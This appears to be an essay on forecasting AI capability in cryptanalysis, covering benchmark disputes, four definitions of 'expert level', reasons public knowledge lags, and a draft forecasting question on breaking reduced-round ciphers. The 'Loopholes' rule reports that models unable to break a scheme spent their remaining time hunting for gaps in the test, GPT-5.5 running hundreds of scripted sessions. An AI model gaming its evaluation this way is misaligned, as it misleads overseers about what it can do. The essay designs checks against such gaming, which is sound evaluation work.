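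None of these forecasts was about an attack on a cryptographic scheme. The closest questions before July 2026 were about Cybench scores and OpenAI's cyber risk rating. The 2025 survey gave the rating a 60% chance of rising from low to medium, which it did.

A specialist made a useful prediction the day after Anthropic announced its attacks. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green argued that symmetric ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, so more hours of machine reasoning probably won't break them. Public-key schemes need a structure that makes calculation easy in one direction and hard in the other, and he thought too few people had studied those structures to rule out better attacks. Four months later, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which fits his prediction. This is only one result, but he had a reason to expect progress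 there that didn't come from a benchmark.

### A dispute over FrontierMath

In December 2025 and January 2026, two members of an online forum argued about whether rising FrontierMath scores were evidence that AI would soon do original mathematics.

The optimist said that they were, because research mathematicians had designed the problems to resemble their own work, so success on them should raise one's estimate at least somewhat. Otherwise, only a discovery could count as evidence that discoveries were coming. The optimist expected Tier 4 to be saturated in about five years, and gave a 60% chance that AI would produce proofs good enough for a respectable mid-ranking journal within roughly six to nine years.

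The sceptic replied that language models had done well on written tests for almost three years without producing one notable new idea. A problem may, like chess, require creativity from people but not from a machine. Benchmark skill had also not had the expected effects elsewhere. For example, models translated well, but demand for human translators was still growing. The sceptic would not say how much a FrontierMath score of 80% by June 2027 would change this view.

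The unit distance disproof came in May 2026, a month before models passed 80%. The sceptic's main evidence, the lack of any notable new idea, was out of date within half a year. The optimist was right that the scores meant something but wrong about the dates by many years. The optimist was also wrong about the order, because the first important proof came when the best Tier 4 score was 48%, not a year or more after saturation. This order is consistent with the simple model of ability and difficulty.

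Part of the sceptic's argument still holds, since GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect Tier 4 score did not carry over to the Erdős problems. The sceptic also allowed that mathematics might suit language models unusually well, in which case success there would be weak evidence about other fields. The attacks on HAWK and AES are evidence against that view for at least one neighbouring field, cryptography, but not for research in general.

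### Four meanings of "expert level"

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Whether that is right depends on what an expert has to do. At least four definitions are reasonable, and they give different dates:

| An expert-level model can... | First model known to do so | Model's release | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
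| reproduce most known practical breaks | Claude Opus 4.6 (30 of 49) | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| break a little-studied scheme | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 (SpoC) | between May and July 2026 | July 2026 |
| improve the best attack on a well-studied scheme | Claude Mythos Preview (HAWK, seven-round AES) | April 2026, to selected organisations | 28 July 2026 |
| contribute an idea that specialists call new | none clearly | | not by early December 2026 |

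For known breaks, the date when models reach expert level depends on the pass mark. Opus 4.6 broke 61% of the Tier 1 schemes in CryptanalysisBench. A pass mark of 80% would move the date to June 2026, when Mythos 5 broke 86%. Mythos 5 reaches 95% only when given sixteen hours per scheme instead of two. Nobody has given human cryptanalysts the same test, so there is no measured expert score to compare with.

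Models' memory of published work also complicates this definition. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists cryptographers' main preprint archive among the models' training data. Fluri and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 was the best at reconstructing published attacks. It rebuilt a known attack on the RLCE encryption scheme in about 100 minutes, while the generally stronger Mythos 5 ran out of time. Human experts know the literature too, and turning a published attack into working code takes skill, though only that of a good research assistant. The published attack on AIMer was too recent for the models to remember, and none of them found its main idea.

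**Little-studied schemes.** The attack on SpoC meets this definition, so models had this ability by July 2026, and possibly earlier. Older Claude models attempted only the schemes with known breaks, and Mythos Preview has no published score, so an earlier model might have found the same flaw if asked to attack SpoC. The definition is also generous, since it requires only one flaw in one neglected scheme.

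**Well-studied schemes.** *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of public review and that the record for seven-round AES had stood since 2013. No result from July fully combines an attack that runs with a target that many people have studied. Mythos Preview's method recovered working keys for two of the designers' HAWK-256 challenges within hours, but fewer people have studied HAWK than AES. The AES attack exists only on paper.

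This milestone may even have come before the second one, since Mythos Preview is older than the two models that broke SpoC. Models don't have to meet the four definitions in order. A model with $100,000 and a promising theorem may weaken a prominent candidate before another model, given two hours, finds a simple flaw in a forgotten candidate.

**New ideas.** Neither Green nor van Gent saw a major new idea in the HAWK attack. An applied cryptographer who read Green's post distinguishes a result's practical importance from its value as a source of ideas for other problems. By those measures, the attack is strong on practical importance and weak on ideas.

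The Möbius Bridge in the AES attack is a better candidate. Green found the attack's techniques interesting but called the attack a small increment, and said models had not yet shown the groundbreaking intuition that real progress against such ciphers would need. The quantum algorithm of November 2026 may be better still, although specialists' first assessment focused on whether it threatened anybody. Cryptographers usually recognise an important idea by using it themselves, which can take years. Depending on how strictly one applies this last definition, models met it in July 2026, in November 2026 or not at all.

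The loosest and strictest definitions are therefore at least ten months apart if we date the first by the release of Opus 4.6 and the last is still unmet. The first three all fall in July 2026 if we date them by when the public learned of them, although the models behind them had appeared over several months. Anyone who fits a curve to the public dates would mistake this cluster for a sudden leap in ability.

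### Why the public learns late

The first delay arises because outsiders can't use some models. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations in April 2026, and the public learned of its attacks on 28 July, three to four months later. AISI estimated in February that the time horizon of the best models on security tasks doubled every 4.7 months, a rate that proved too slow. Even at that rate, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8 during the delay. The delay for the November results on lattices is unknown because Anthropic did not release the models.

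Safeguards can hide a released model's abilities. The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Claude Fable 5 blocked the CryptanalysisBench tests, so neither model has a score, and a forecaster should treat this as missing data rather than as failure. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, so the model could evidently do serious work on the scheme despite having no score.

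People who find an attack also have good reasons to keep it private for a while. Anthropic kept its HAWK attack private for a month or two after telling the scheme's designers, and its lattice results for two weeks after showing them to outside specialists. These delays were short, but the attacks endangered no one. If a model broke a cipher in everyday use, the model's developer would have good reason to wait until banks and browser makers had replaced the cipher, which could take years. The public would therefore probably learn about the most important milestone last.

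Checking results also takes time. Anthropic spent far longer checking the attack on AES than the model took to find it, and Green now considers checking the main bottleneck.

Benchmarks use far smaller budgets than the searches that produced the discoveries. A model that fails on a benchmark's budget might therefore succeed for a company willing to spend $100,000. The public learns about such successes only when the company decides to report them.

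All these delays make the recorded date later than the real one. Other errors make it earlier, as when people counted old solutions found in the literature as new solutions to Erdős problems. A good forecasting question has to be written to avoid both kinds of error.

### A question for forecasters

The following draft uses the CryptanalysisBench challenge set, which contains seven reduced-round ciphers whose best published attacks are too slow to run. Fluri and colleagues describe the set as far from saturated.

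> By 31 December 2027, will an AI system have produced a program that recovers the secret key of at least one of the seven ciphers in the challenge set, with the numbers of rounds listed in July 2026?

1. **Checking.** A referee runs the program against five fresh random keys, and it must recover at least three. Each run may use 10,000 core-hours, about a day on 400 processor cores. At a billion operations per second per core, that is roughly 2^55 operations, some fifty times fewer than the cheapest published attack on any of the seven needs. Several keys are necessary because an attack may work only on some, as Anthropic found with LEA.
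2. **Loopholes.** The referee keeps the keys on a separate machine, and a win through a fault in the testing software does not count. This is a real risk. When models could not break a full-strength scheme, most of them spent their remaining time looking for gaps in the test, and GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of scripted sessions in each such search.
3. **Unreleased models and private disclosure.** Any model counts, released or not. A developer who wants to keep an attack secret can publish a fingerprint of the program, made with a standard hash function, before the deadline. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the attack but later proves that the program already existed. The developer then has until 31 December 2028 to hand the program to the referee.
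4. **Human help.** People may choose the target, supply published papers and encourage the model, but they may not contribute a cryptographic idea. The developer gives the full record of messages to five cryptanalysts with no ties to the company, who decide this point by majority vote.
5. **Budget.** There is no spending limit for a "yes", but the developer must report the total cost, including failed attempts on all seven ciphers. A companion question allows at most $10,000 in total.
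6. **Safeguards.** A "no" has two versions. It is a *tested no* if at least two developers, or outsiders with unrestricted access to their best models, report having spent $100,000 or more on the set without success. Otherwise it is an *untested no*. Forecasters give a separate probability for each outcome.

The last rule matters most for learning from the answer, because an ordinary "no" would look like evidence that models lack the ability even if nobody had tried or safeguards had stopped everyone who did.

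The question covers only attacks that can be run. If it had been open in July 2026, neither headline result would have counted, since HAWK is not among the seven ciphers and nobody can run the AES attack. The attack on LEA would not have counted either, because LEA isn't in the set. But it is the kind of advance the question is about, so forecasters shouldn't put the chance of a "yes" near zero. Theoretical attacks need a separate question, with more time for checking and a panel to confirm the operation count and that no earlier paper did better.
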